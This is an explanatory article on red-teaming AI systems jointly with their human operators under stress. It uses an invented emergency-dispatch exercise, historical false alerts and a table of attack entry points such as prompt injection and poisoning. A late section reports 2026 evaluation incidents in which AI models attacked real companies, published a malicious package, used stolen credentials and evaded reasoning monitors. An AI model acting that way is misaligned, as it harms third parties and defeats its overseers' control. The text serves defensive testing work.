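# Red-teaming AI systems together with their human operators under extreme conditions

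## What is tested when an AI and its operators are attacked together?

In red-teaming, an authorised group plays the adversary so that an organisation can find out how it can fail before a real opponent does. In artificial intelligence, the term usually means trying to make a model produce something false, harmful or forbidden. In a smaller body of work, testers attack an AI system while its operators are on duty and short of time, sleep or information. An operator is anyone who uses or supervises an AI system, or acts on its output, as part of a job.

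Suppose a red team tests an emergency call centre at two in the morning, when four dispatchers are in the eleventh hour of a shift. An AI aid transcribes the calls, marks those that repeat an incident already on the board, and suggests a priority for the rest. With the director's consent, the red team works on a copy of the phone system and floods the lines with calls about a motorway crash that ambulances have already reached. One caller plays a man whose wife has collapsed in a house near the crash, and the red team has worded his call so that the aid marks it as another report of the crash. The dispatcher who sees that suggestion has nineteen callers waiting. She will catch the error if she plays back the recording, but if she accepts the suggestion, no ambulance will be sent to the house.

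The scene is invented, but its parts exist. In New Orleans an AI agent answers a 911 call when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already on record, as Tyler (2026) reported in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*. The agent asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash, and any reply except "yes" sends the caller back to the queue for a human. In Oakland in 2023, more than 123,000 callers, 40 per cent of the total, waited at least 40 seconds for an answer from a centre whose staff worked mandatory overtime, according to Mother Jones' *America's 911 system is facing its own emergency* (2026). Attackers also target emergency call centres. The FBI warned the public in *Telephony Denial of Service Attacks Can Disrupt Emergency Call Center Operations* about floods of calls that keep genuine ones from getting through.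 In August 2026 malware disrupted 911 routing and police and fire dispatch in Suisun City, California, as CBS News reported in *Northern California city declares emergency after malware disrupts 911, public safety systems*.

### The joint system

In the invented scene, the aid makes the first error and the dispatcher lets it through, so both contribute to the missing ambulance. The test covers the *joint system*, which is an AI system and its operators treated as one unit that succeeds or fails at a task.

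In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods argued that designers should judge a machine and its user as a pair, and call a design effective if the two together do better than either could alone. He asked readers to imagine a computer consultant whose designers judge it by whether its solutions are usually correct. The user types in the data the machine requests, reads its solution, and accepts or overrides it. The user must both gather data and filter out bad answers, but the designers have given little thought to the filtering. Because users are responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject the solution, some find grounds to reject nearly everything, while others, for whom a mistaken override would have serious consequences, stop overriding at all. Woods warned that a badly coupled pair may do worse than the machine by itself.

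In the model Woods used, how well a person filters a machine's solutions depends on their sensitivity and their response criterion. Sensitivity is the ability to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. The response criterion is how much evidence the person wants before accepting or rejecting a solution, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. The red team in the call centre is working on both, and a test of the aid alone would miss both effects. The team words a wrong suggestion to look like the correct ones around it, which lowers sensitivity. Every check also keeps nineteen callers waiting longer, which moves the criterion towards acceptance.

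Analysts choose where the joint system ends, and Baxter (2011) explains in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* that this boundary depends on the system's purpose and on what the analyst wants to know. During the Suisun City incident, dispatchers took calls through the county's centre. A test that covered only the city's own desks would have recorded a collapse and missed this workable fallback.

### The model, the software and the crew

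A red team can attack a model on its own, the software system built around the model, or that system together with its operators.

Testing the model alone means sending it inputs and scoring its outputs, which is easy to repeat many times. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, ran 22,500 attacks on five models to measure how the wording of a red team's instructions affects its success rate. Such a test leaves out the setting where the model will be used. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives the example of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Its developers learned why only by going into the clinics. The surroundings alone caused this failure, without any attacker.

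A test of the software system covers the model plus its data feeds, the tools it can call, its permissions, the screens, and whatever takes over when a component fails. Testers can find cases where a harmless-looking model error triggers a harmful action downstream. The test's weakness is the step where a human approves the output. If testers assume that the human will catch bad outputs, they overstate the system's safety. If they leave the human out, they may report as disasters many errors that any dispatcher would have rejected as obviously wrong.

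Requiring human approval has failed as a safeguard in practice. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which the software identifies and ranks threats and a person must decide to fire. In 2003 Patriot units in Iraq shot at coalition aircraft that the system had misclassified, and three people died. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, point out that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human operator approved firing on a misidentified target. The crew was meant to be a safeguard, but it had trained by rote drill and learned to react fast and trust the system.

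Only a test that includes the operators can expose how they and the AI fail together. However, a crew can work through only a few scenarios in a day, while an automated attacker can make thousands of attempts on a model. The results may not hold for another crew, interface or time of day, and the test team cannot tell from a bad outcome alone whether to fix the model, the screen or the shift pattern. Tests without a crew therefore remain useful, partly for finding wrong outputs worth showing to a crew.

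### From war games to chatbots

Red-teaming has tested people from the start. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. In these games, the red team tested a commander's judgement by attacking the commander's plan.

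A second line of red-teaming developed in computer security. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending teams to imitate attackers against classified systems, and by the 1990s companies were hiring "tiger teams" for similar work. After the attacks of September 2001 the two lines drew closer. The Pentagon set up formal red-team units, and a school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge their own side's assumptions. *Farewell US Army's Red Team, Long Live Red Teaming*, an article in the Australian defence publication The Forge, calls the school's effort a "brief foray". Security red-teaming lasted, and it tests people as well as computers. A modern engagement may include deceptive emails to staff, attempts to walk into a building, and a check on whether the defenders notice anything. NIST's *red team* glossary entry, the official US definition, describes a group authorised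 to emulate an adversary's attack, partly to show what works for the defenders "in an operational environment".

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues think that red-teaming began as critical thinking about a whole undertaking, and that AI developers have narrowed it to a search for flaws in finished models. They want red teams to attack the model, which they call "micro-level" work, and also to do "macro-level" work. This means following the AI system through seven stages, from the first decision to build it to its retirement, and asking at each what could go wrong between the technology, its users and the organisation. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) makes a related proposal to merge AI red teams with cybersecurity red teams, which already have rules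 of engagement and experience in imitating realistic adversaries.

Majumdar and colleagues base their criticism on the literature and do not count exercises. The review by Feffer and colleagues, a year later, covers 228 works on AI red-teaming, 190 of them on automated methods. It finds targets ranging from chat models to deployed agents that can act through tools, so the range of software tested has widened since the criticism. The review also lists thirteen ways in which red-teaming instructions vary, including the attackers' expertise, pay and time limits, but none concerns the people who operate the target. Because it deals with instructions and leaves out conventional cybersecurity exercises, the review cannot prove that nobody tests crews. It does suggest that few AI red-teaming instructions specify the state of the operator.

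Majumdar and colleagues tell red teams to ask how users might come to over-rely on a system, but they treat this as a question to discuss during design. Testing a tired crew with a compromised system goes further, and older military and industrial traditions offer more guidance on how to do that.

### What counts as extreme

The relevant conditions are time pressure, overload, fatigue, degraded information, high stakes and rare events, and they usually occur together. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship the year before. Degraded information can simply mean getting no reply. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues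 quote, told crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if they could get no correct reply from its identification equipment and had no time to investigate.

Rare events are hard for operators because they interrupt long periods with nothing to do. After the Patriot shootings, Major General Michael Vane described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic", as quoted in Breaking Defense. AI systems are also weakest in rare events, which tend to lie outside their training data. The National Academies committee adds that operators of a brittle system may also have to watch it for signs of attack.

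Test teams can recreate some extreme conditions. The *stress load* of a test is the time pressure, workload, fatigue or missing information that they deliberately put on operators. They cannot recreate real stakes, and a crew that knows it is in an exercise already expects the rare event. Kahn and colleagues note that time constraints, workload and difficulty can worsen or reduce over-reliance on automation, which is a good reason to measure the effect instead of assuming it.

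### What operators do, and how reliance goes wrong

What an attacker needs from an operator depends on the operator's role. In one role, the operator makes the decision with advice from the AI. Seattle's fire dispatchers, for example, receive AI prompts during medical calls but keep "the ultimate authority" over each call, according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026). To succeed against this arrangement, an attack has to lead the operator to a wrong conclusion.

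In the second role, the operator approves each action the machine proposes, so the attacker needs only the operator's approval. Operators can come to give that approval without thinking. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes a radiotherapy machine that halted so often, with such uninformative messages, that its operators got used to pressing a key to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted it repeatedly and gave a patient repeated overdoses.

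In the third role, the machine acts and the operator watches, ready to intervene. Patriot and Aegis both have a mode that fires on threats meeting set criteria unless a human halts it. An attacker then only needs to delay the operator. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, observe that automation in general turns people into supervisors, and that supervising often makes their work more complicated.

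Operators in any role can rely on the machine too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, as when the dispatcher hears a man say that his wife is not breathing and still files the call under the crash. *Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right, as when a dispatcher stops sampling the calls that the aid has closed. Kahn and colleagues put both under automation bias, as errors of commission and omission respectively, while Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, connect automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. The second usage is more useful for a red team, because planting a false alarm and suppressing a true one are different attacks. According to the review *Complacency and bias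 in human use of automation* (2010), complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as they do in a flooded call centre.

The opposite failure is *under-reliance*, in which people reject what a system can do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) calls this "disuse." For example, a dispatcher who has seen three silly suggestions tonight might ignore the fourth, which is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, since Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing and the crew reported a military one descending. But by their own account, the crew seems not to have taken the information in, which overload would explain just as well as distrust.

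*Trust calibration* lies between the two. It is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches how reliable the system is on the case at hand. Wischnewski et al. (2023) describe trust as calibrated when a system's perceived trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. For example, a dispatcher with calibrated trust might accept the aid's street addresses, which are nearly always right, but replay the audio whenever it closes a call as a duplicate. Matching reliance to the individual case matters most when there is an adversary. Suppose the aid is right 98 times in 100 and the dispatcher trusts it accordingly. Ordinary faults would reach her more or less by chance, but a red team picks the two calls in which the aid is wrong and times them for when she is too busy to check.

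## How is such an exercise planned and run?

A dispatcher who misses a planted call during a surge might have missed an ordinary call at the same moment. Most of the planning therefore goes into a comparison that shows what the attack added. Testers have to run the same shift with and without the attack, and with and without the surge, and keep everything else the same.

This section uses the invented example of a dispatch centre that employs 48 dispatchers in crews of four. While callers wait, an AI aid asks each of them what is wrong and ranks the queue by urgency. Dispatchers normally take the caller at the top, but they can read the aid's one-line summary of every waiting call and choose a different caller. The director wants to know whether crews can keep using the ranking when somebody is trying to corrupt it. She agrees to a test with four conditions: normal load and a surge, each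 with and without an attack.

### The claim and the adversary

The director's question is too vague to test, so the planners turn it into a claim that a result could contradict. Their claim is that a crew using the aid will send an ambulance within five minutes of a life-threatening call arriving, even if an attacker misleads the aid during a surge. They write this down before the exercise so that nobody can loosen the five-minute limit after a bad result.

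Nuclear regulators work in a similar way. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), usually known as NUREG-0711, sets out how staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should judge tests of a control room and its crew. The NRC expects a company to name in advance the measures for each scenario and the standard each must meet, and to separate the measures that decide pass or fail from those that only help to explain what went wrong. In the dispatch centre, the five-minute limit decides whether the team passes, and how often a dispatcher opens a transcript helps to explain a failure.

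Next the planners describe the attacker. Cyber red teams do this by writing down the goals, resources and usual methods of a particular kind of opponent, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends that AI red teams do the same. It compares 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams, and none of the AI papers reports a planning stage before the attack. One common mistake is to ignore an easier route to the same harm. At a dispatch centre, an attacker can flood the phone lines without touching the AI. The surge without an attack will show whether flooding alone makes crews miss the five-minute limit. If it does, the centre should buy phone capacity before it works on the ranking.

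The planners choose as the attacker an extortion gang that can place many calls and speak to the aid as any caller can, but cannot enter the centre's network or see its screens. The red team therefore gets no inside access, only 200 practice calls to a copy of the aid. The planners assume a patient outsider could make about that many calls over some months without attracting notice.

The red team and the centre then sign *rules of engagement*, which fix the scope of the test, the attacker to imitate, the forbidden actions and the legal position. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* makes the host responsible for defining the scope and the results it wants, and for protecting good-faith testers from legal action. It makes the red team responsible for staying within the agreed bounds and reporting its findings through the agreed channel. In the example, the red team may only write words for callers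 to speak. It may not impersonate a colleague, use a real resident's name or contact a dispatcher outside the test.

### The setting

Exercises take place in roughly five kinds of setting, which differ in their realism and drawbacks. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a scenario. This is inexpensive and quickly exposes problems such as a missing phone number or two managers who each think the other is in charge, but it doesn't test whether people notice problems under pressure. In a desk experiment, individuals judge cases on a screen with advice that the researcher has made wrong for some of the cases. This yields hundreds of judgements, though usually without a crew or interruptions. A simulator reproduces the workplace. A cyber range is an isolated copy of a computer network on which attackers and defenders use real tools. In a field exercise, the crew works with its real equipment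 in real surroundings, where mistakes can hurt people.

The dispatch planners choose a simulator because they need a crew to work through a queue of calls under time pressure. They first hold a tabletop session with two supervisors, who point out that crews share information by shouting across the room. Separate booths would have prevented this.

The NRC wants the simulator to include displays and controls that the scenario never uses, because nearby equipment affects how people use the rest. It also wants the noise of the real air-handling units, and data that arrives with the same delay as in the plant. For the dispatch centre, the simulator would need to reproduce the few seconds that the aid takes to post a summary. Dispatchers who got summaries faster than in real life would have more time to read them, and would catch more errors than they do at work.

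### The crews and what they know

The NRC tells companies to use as participants the operators who will work with the system, not engineers or trainers, and to avoid anyone who belongs to the design organisation, took part in an earlier evaluation or was picked for performing well. The dispatch centre chooses eight crews, 32 people in all, with the centre's usual mix of experience. It keeps the other 16 dispatchers out of the test because it will need fresh crews later to retest any repair.

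Every crew has already taken the centre's ordinary course on the aid. The planners add half an hour of practice in the simulator so that crews are not still learning its controls during the first run. They give no training on attacks because colleagues on the live desks have had none.

Operators must know they are in an exercise. A company can send its staff fake phishing emails without warning, but putting fake calls in a dispatch centre's live queue might leave a real caller waiting. The planners announce the exercise but withhold part of its content. Each dispatcher signs a consent form stating that all the calls are simulated and that in some runs the aid may make mistakes or come under attack. The exercise staff will not say which runs until they explain everything afterwards.

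Crews who get this warning will look harder for an attack. The planners could avoid this by lying, for instance by telling crews that the exercise tests a new screen layout, but they decide against it because dispatchers who feel tricked may distrust the aid, the managers and the next exercise. Every crew hears the same warning before all four conditions, so the comparison between conditions should remain largely valid, even if all the crews are more alert than on a real night.

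The wording of the briefing can also change how people perform, so the NRC asks for standard written instructions. It lists four ways in which participants may bias a result without meaning to deceive anyone. They may want a particular outcome, try to give the testers the result they seem to want, guess how performance is supposed to vary between conditions, or work harder because somebody is watching.

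Crews also need protection from the exercise. The dispatchers can withdraw at any point without giving a reason, and their managers see results only by crew number. The planners leave out calls about dying children, schedule a twenty-minute break after each run and have a counsellor on site. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends recovery services for red-teamers who handle disturbing material, and the same reasoning applies to role-players who spend a morning acting out heart attacks.

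### Injects and the order of runs

An *inject* is an event that staff release into the exercise at a set moment. Planners can easily choose injects that make the system look better than it is. The NRC warns companies against scenarios with only good outcomes, scenarios that are easy to stage, and "textbook" accidents that match the written procedures. It also asks for scenarios designed to provoke human error, to test whether the crew recovers. In one of its examples, a tube ruptures in a reactor's steam generator when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it are not working. The remaining signs are small changes in pressure and water level that could have other causes, so the crew must diagnose the rupture from its knowledge of the plant.

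Each run in the dispatch exercise lasts 45 minutes and contains 24 scored calls, or about one every two minutes. A surge run adds 36 callers who all report the same motorway crash. Four of the 24 scored calls are target calls, in which the caller has a life-threatening emergency. The emergencies are the same with and without an attack, and only the caller's wording differs.

| Minute | Inject | When it happens |
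|---|---|---|
| 0 | The crew takes over a board with two open incidents and ten free ambulances | Every run |
| 5 | A caller reports a motorway crash | Every run; in a surge, 36 more callers report it over the next half hour |
| 9 | The aid ranks a sprained ankle first, an error copied from the centre's own log | Every run |
| 12, 20, 27, 34 | A target call arrives | Every run; in an attack, the wording leads the aid to rank it near the bottom |
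| 22 | One ambulance breaks down | Every run |
| 45 | Staff end the run | Every run |

The sprained ankle, a fault not chosen to do harm, gives the planners a sample of how crews handle the aid's everyday mistakes. The exercise includes ten ambulances so that the task is possible. If even a crew that ranked every call perfectly would run out of vehicles, the planners could learn nothing about the attack from a late ambulance. They check that the task is possible with a pilot crew of supervisors, whose results they discard.

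All eight crews work under all four conditions, which lets the planners compare each crew with itself. The order needs care, because crews get better with practice, get tired, and grow suspicious after an attack. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random unless the number of crews is quite large, since a small random draw can easily come out lopsided. It asks companies to balance the order by design. The dispatch planners use this plan:

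| Crews | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | No attack, normal | No attack, surge | Attack, surge | Attack, normal |
| 2 and 6 | No attack, surge | Attack, normal | No attack, normal | Attack, surge |
| 3 and 7 | Attack, normal | Attack, surge | No attack, surge | No attack, normal |
| 4 and 8 | Attack, surge | No attack, normal | Attack, normal | No attack, surge |

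Each of the four conditions comes first, second, third and last equally often, and follows each of the others equally often. The planners write four sets of calls and play them to every crew in the same order, so no crew hears a call twice. Because the order of conditions varies between crews, two crews hear each set under each condition. An unusually hard set therefore cannot make one condition look worse than another.

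The runs without an attack are the *baseline runs* for the attack, and the runs at normal load are the baseline for the surge. The centre also needs to have crews handle the same calls with the aid switched off, to learn whether they are better off with it at all, but the planners put this off until the following year. They do replay the calls through the aid straight away with nobody at the desks, which costs almost nothing and shows what the crew adds. The planners also leave out fatigue. Every session starts at nine in the morning, so the director will learn nothing about how crews perform at two in the morning, although the NRC asks companies to include night-shift work where they can.

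### Who does what on the day

The dispatchers do their normal job. The red team, which wrote the attack wording weeks earlier, only watches from another room. The exercise staff release the injects, run the simulator and can stop the test. Eight role-players voice the callers, using cards that give the facts and cover questions a dispatcher is likely to ask. Two observers sit behind the crew and note who reads a transcript, who asks a colleague and who overrides the ranking.

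The observers do not know whether an attack is under way. They can hear a surge, but the target calls sound like emergencies whether or not there is an attack. This guards against a problem the NRC describes, in which testers give participants small cues without noticing, or judge the design more kindly than an outsider would. For the same reason, the NRC wants no one on the validation team to have worked on the design, although members may work for the same organisation.

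Companies that red-team AI do not always separate the people who attack a system from those who work on fixing it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. In several organisations the same person attacked a system, diagnosed the weakness and proposed the fix, partly because staff were short and the systems changed quickly. One outsourced red-teamer recalled that angry managers had ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the red-teamer said, referring to the defending side. Another worked from a fixed list of keywords, and the team's discussions never went beyond it.

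The interviewees were young, and more than half had under a year's experience, so the study is a poor guide to how mature red teams behave. It also excluded two people who tested AI in textile factories, because their work concerned faulty cloth rather than harm to users. Even so, it shows the pressure an exercise director has to withstand. In the dispatch centre, the exercise staff come from a neighbouring county and have no stake in the aid. The centre's director can cancel the whole exercise, but she cannot halt a run on the grounds that the crew is losing.

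The simulator logs every ranking, every click and each ambulance's departure time, and cameras record the room. After each run, the dispatchers fill in a short form about their workload and anything that seemed odd. The staff also log their own mistakes. The NRC asks for a log of deviations from the procedure and any unusual events that might affect how people later interpret the results. If a role-player forgets the line that misleads the aid, for example, the target call in that run was not an attack, and the analyst needs to know that.

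A scenario also needs written criteria for ending it. It normally ends at minute 45, but the staff stop it early if a dispatcher asks them to, if the live desks need the crew, if the simulator freezes for more than two minutes, or if any simulated message turns up outside the training room. They agree on a phrase that means "this is real", so that nobody mistakes a role-player's real collapse for acting.

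A harder reason to stop is that the exercise has exposed a weakness in the live service. Suppose the first crew misses three of its four target calls in a surge. The live desks use the same aid, so a real attacker could exploit the same weakness tonight. Warning the live desks would also warn the crews still to be tested, who work those desks between sessions. If the staff say nothing, they protect their data but leave the public at risk. The rules of engagement should settle this in advance. In the example, the staff must tell the director within the hour about any weakness that could lead to a death, even if that spoils the remaining runs.

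### Debriefing, repair and retest

After its fourth run, each crew meets with the staff. The staff first ask what the dispatchers noticed and why they chose the calls they did, then explain which runs contained an attack. Hearing the explanation first would change what the dispatchers remember. The crew then watches a replay of one target call. The staff ask everyone to keep the details private until the last crew has finished four weeks later, when all eight crews receive the full results.

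A call may be missed because the aid was too easy to mislead, because the summary was too short to reveal the problem, or because the dispatcher was following a local rule to clear the top of the queue first. The team therefore traces each failure back through the recordings before it proposes a repair. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* points out that many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, so the repair often has to add safeguards around the model. For example, the centre might keep the ranking but require a dispatcher to read the whole queue every three minutes.

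The aid's other customers also need to hear about the weakness. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* describes how researchers reported a way to extract training data from a model and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

The retest uses four of the fresh crews, one for each order of runs, because people who have seen the replay would be watching for the trick. The red team also gets another 200 practice calls to develop new wording. If the red team had to reuse its old wording, the centre would learn only that it had blocked one attack, and a real gang would try another. The usual obstacle is lack of time. The red-teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed often tested a product after it was finished and just before its release, which leaves little time for a repair and less for a retest.

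### When test data reaches a live system

The most important safety measure is keeping the exercise separate from live systems, and even experienced organisations have failed to do so. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian organisation that watches for missile attacks, reported a massive attack on North America. Test scenario data had entered the live warning computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The false attack appeared simultaneously on screens at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president.

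NORAD could check the warning against two independent kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a launch and ground radars track the missile itself, so a real attack should appear on both (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*). The checks exposed the false warning in eight minutes according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, or in less than six according to a US diplomatic account from the time. Five days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

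According to the National Security Archive, software simulating an attack was running as a test on NORAD's computers and somehow reached the regular warning display. The Archive calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate test facility, and GAO concluded that this kind of false alert should not recur.

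Test data passed as real twice more in March 1980. *NORAD False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980), a declassified set of memos, covers both cases. On 5 March, a computer at a radar site not yet in service processed a simulated target as real. On 6 March, a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia was in the wrong position during a test. Before the second test, staff had notified every user 72 hours in advance, lit warning lights at NORAD and opened a voice line to everyone involved. Everyone who might act on the data therefore knew that a test was under way, and they learned of the mistake immediately. No forces reacted on either day.

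In June 1980 a faulty chip caused another alert, and the search for the fault caused one more. NORAD checked its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some zeros into twos. To find the fault, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration again. Hart and Goldwater record that the error came back three days after the first alert, and bomber crews again ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A retest on a live system is as risky as the first test. NORAD later gave its line checks a format that nobody could mistake for an attack.

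### The 2026 tests that reached real companies

The same boundary failed in 2026 with AI models as participants. Anthropic was testing the hacking ability of its Claude models with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, and a later search found a fourth.

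In one case the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, and each time continued the attack after recognising that the system was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to go further. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

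In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure, reasoning that the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September, after its researchers replayed the transcripts from chosen points and changed the evidence the model saw. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history of the run, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuit of the task. It also conceded that it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of the replays.

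The exercise design was at fault on either reading. The instructions did not state which systems were in scope. Nobody checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the logs during the runs. The earliest of the four incidents dates from January, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a breakout by its own models. The first two affected companies that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

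Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Exercise staff therefore need evidence that does not depend on the participant's account, such as a record of network traffic. Cutting the internet connection will not solve every problem either. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

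AI adds another way for invented events to be mistaken for real ones, according to *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, an October 2026 analysis in Eurasia Review. One AI assistant might summarise an invented missile strike, a second might turn the summary into a briefing, and a third might retrieve the briefing and recommend a response. If the exercise label is lost along the way, an officer sees three documents that agree, all derived from one invented event. The article reports no such accident. It proposes that exercise directors deliberately test the boundary between the exercise and live systems, for example by removing a label or sending a simulated order towards a protected live service, and record how far the material gets.

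The dispatch planners borrow from all of this. Before the first crew arrives, a technician tries to reach the live board, the radio and the internet from every machine in the training room. The simulated addresses are in a fictional district, so the live software would reject them. The passwords expire after each session. The supervisor on the live desks knows when each run starts and ends and has an open line to the exercise staff, as at NORAD on 6 March.

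### What the rules require

No rule discussed here requires the whole dispatch exercise, though several require parts of it. US nuclear regulation comes closest on the human side. In its review plan, the NRC (2016) expects an application for an operating licence to address all twelve elements of NUREG-0711, including validation with crews. The conditions to sample include equipment failures, accidents, overload and fatigue, but no deliberate attacker. NUREG-0711 is guidance for the NRC's reviewers. In 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a new licensing rule for advanced reactors with its own human-factors requirement, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*. The NRC is also revising its other regulations wholesale, according to its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

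The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface. The directive does not prescribe how tired or overloaded those operators should be during the test.

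Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system. They must be able to disregard or override its output and stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires the system to be accurate, robust and resistant to attack, including through manipulated inputs. AI that ranks emergency calls is on the Act's high-risk list, so both articles would cover the invented centre's aid if the centre were in the EU. Neither article requires testing the software and its operators together, so a developer could satisfy Article 14 with a well-designed override button and Article 15 with attacks on the software alone. These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

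## Which attacks do test teams use?

The red team in the dispatch exercise could attack only through what callers said. Other attackers could alter what a camera captures, add false records to a model's training data, or phone a dispatcher and pretend to be the shift manager. Test teams can sort attacks by where they enter the joint system, because the entry point largely determines what the operator can notice.

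| Where the attack enters | Typical attacks | What the operator is likely to see |
|---|---|---|
| Physical scene and sensors | Decoys, altered objects, jammed or spoofed signals | A plausible wrong label, or a gap where a reading should be |
| Data and models | Poisoned training data, adversarial examples, stolen models | A system that works normally except on the attacker's cases |
| Text and images fed to a language model | Prompt injection | A tidy summary or finished task with something added or missing |
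| The display | Misleading explanations, false confidence | Good reasons for a wrong answer |
| The operator | Impersonation, cloned voices, false reports, floods of alarms | A colleague's request, or more than one person can handle |
| Links between people and machines | Delay, loss of communication | An old picture that looks current, or silence |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on the AI half of a joint system. It sorts them by the type of AI, the stage of its life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs (an integrity violation), or extract private information. With generative AI, an attacker may also want to bypass the limits on what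 the model will produce. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the results. The extortion gang in the dispatch exercise is a black-box attacker attempting an integrity violation.

The taxonomy leaves conventional computer intrusion to other catalogues and excludes unintentional errors. Its index also has no class for attacks on the people who use the system. Where people do appear, they are often the standard for whether a change to an input is noticeable. An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered, often slightly, so that a model misreads it. Researchers commonly try to make the change too small for a human to notice, but this matters only if somebody examines the input. A dispatcher who reads a one-line summary never hears the audio behind it, so the attacker doesn't need to hide the change from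 the dispatcher.

### The scene and its sensors

An image model may learn to classify objects by details that people ignore, so an attacker who changes those details can change the label while a person still sees the same object. Researchers have printed spectacle frames that make face recognition mistake the wearer for somebody else, and have put black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misreads them. Physical changes like these are harder to make than digital ones because they must keep working as the distance, angle and light change. Cruder methods require less knowledge of the model. A decoy imitates an object that the sensor expects, jamming drowns out a signal, and spoofing substitutes a false signal that the receiver accepts.

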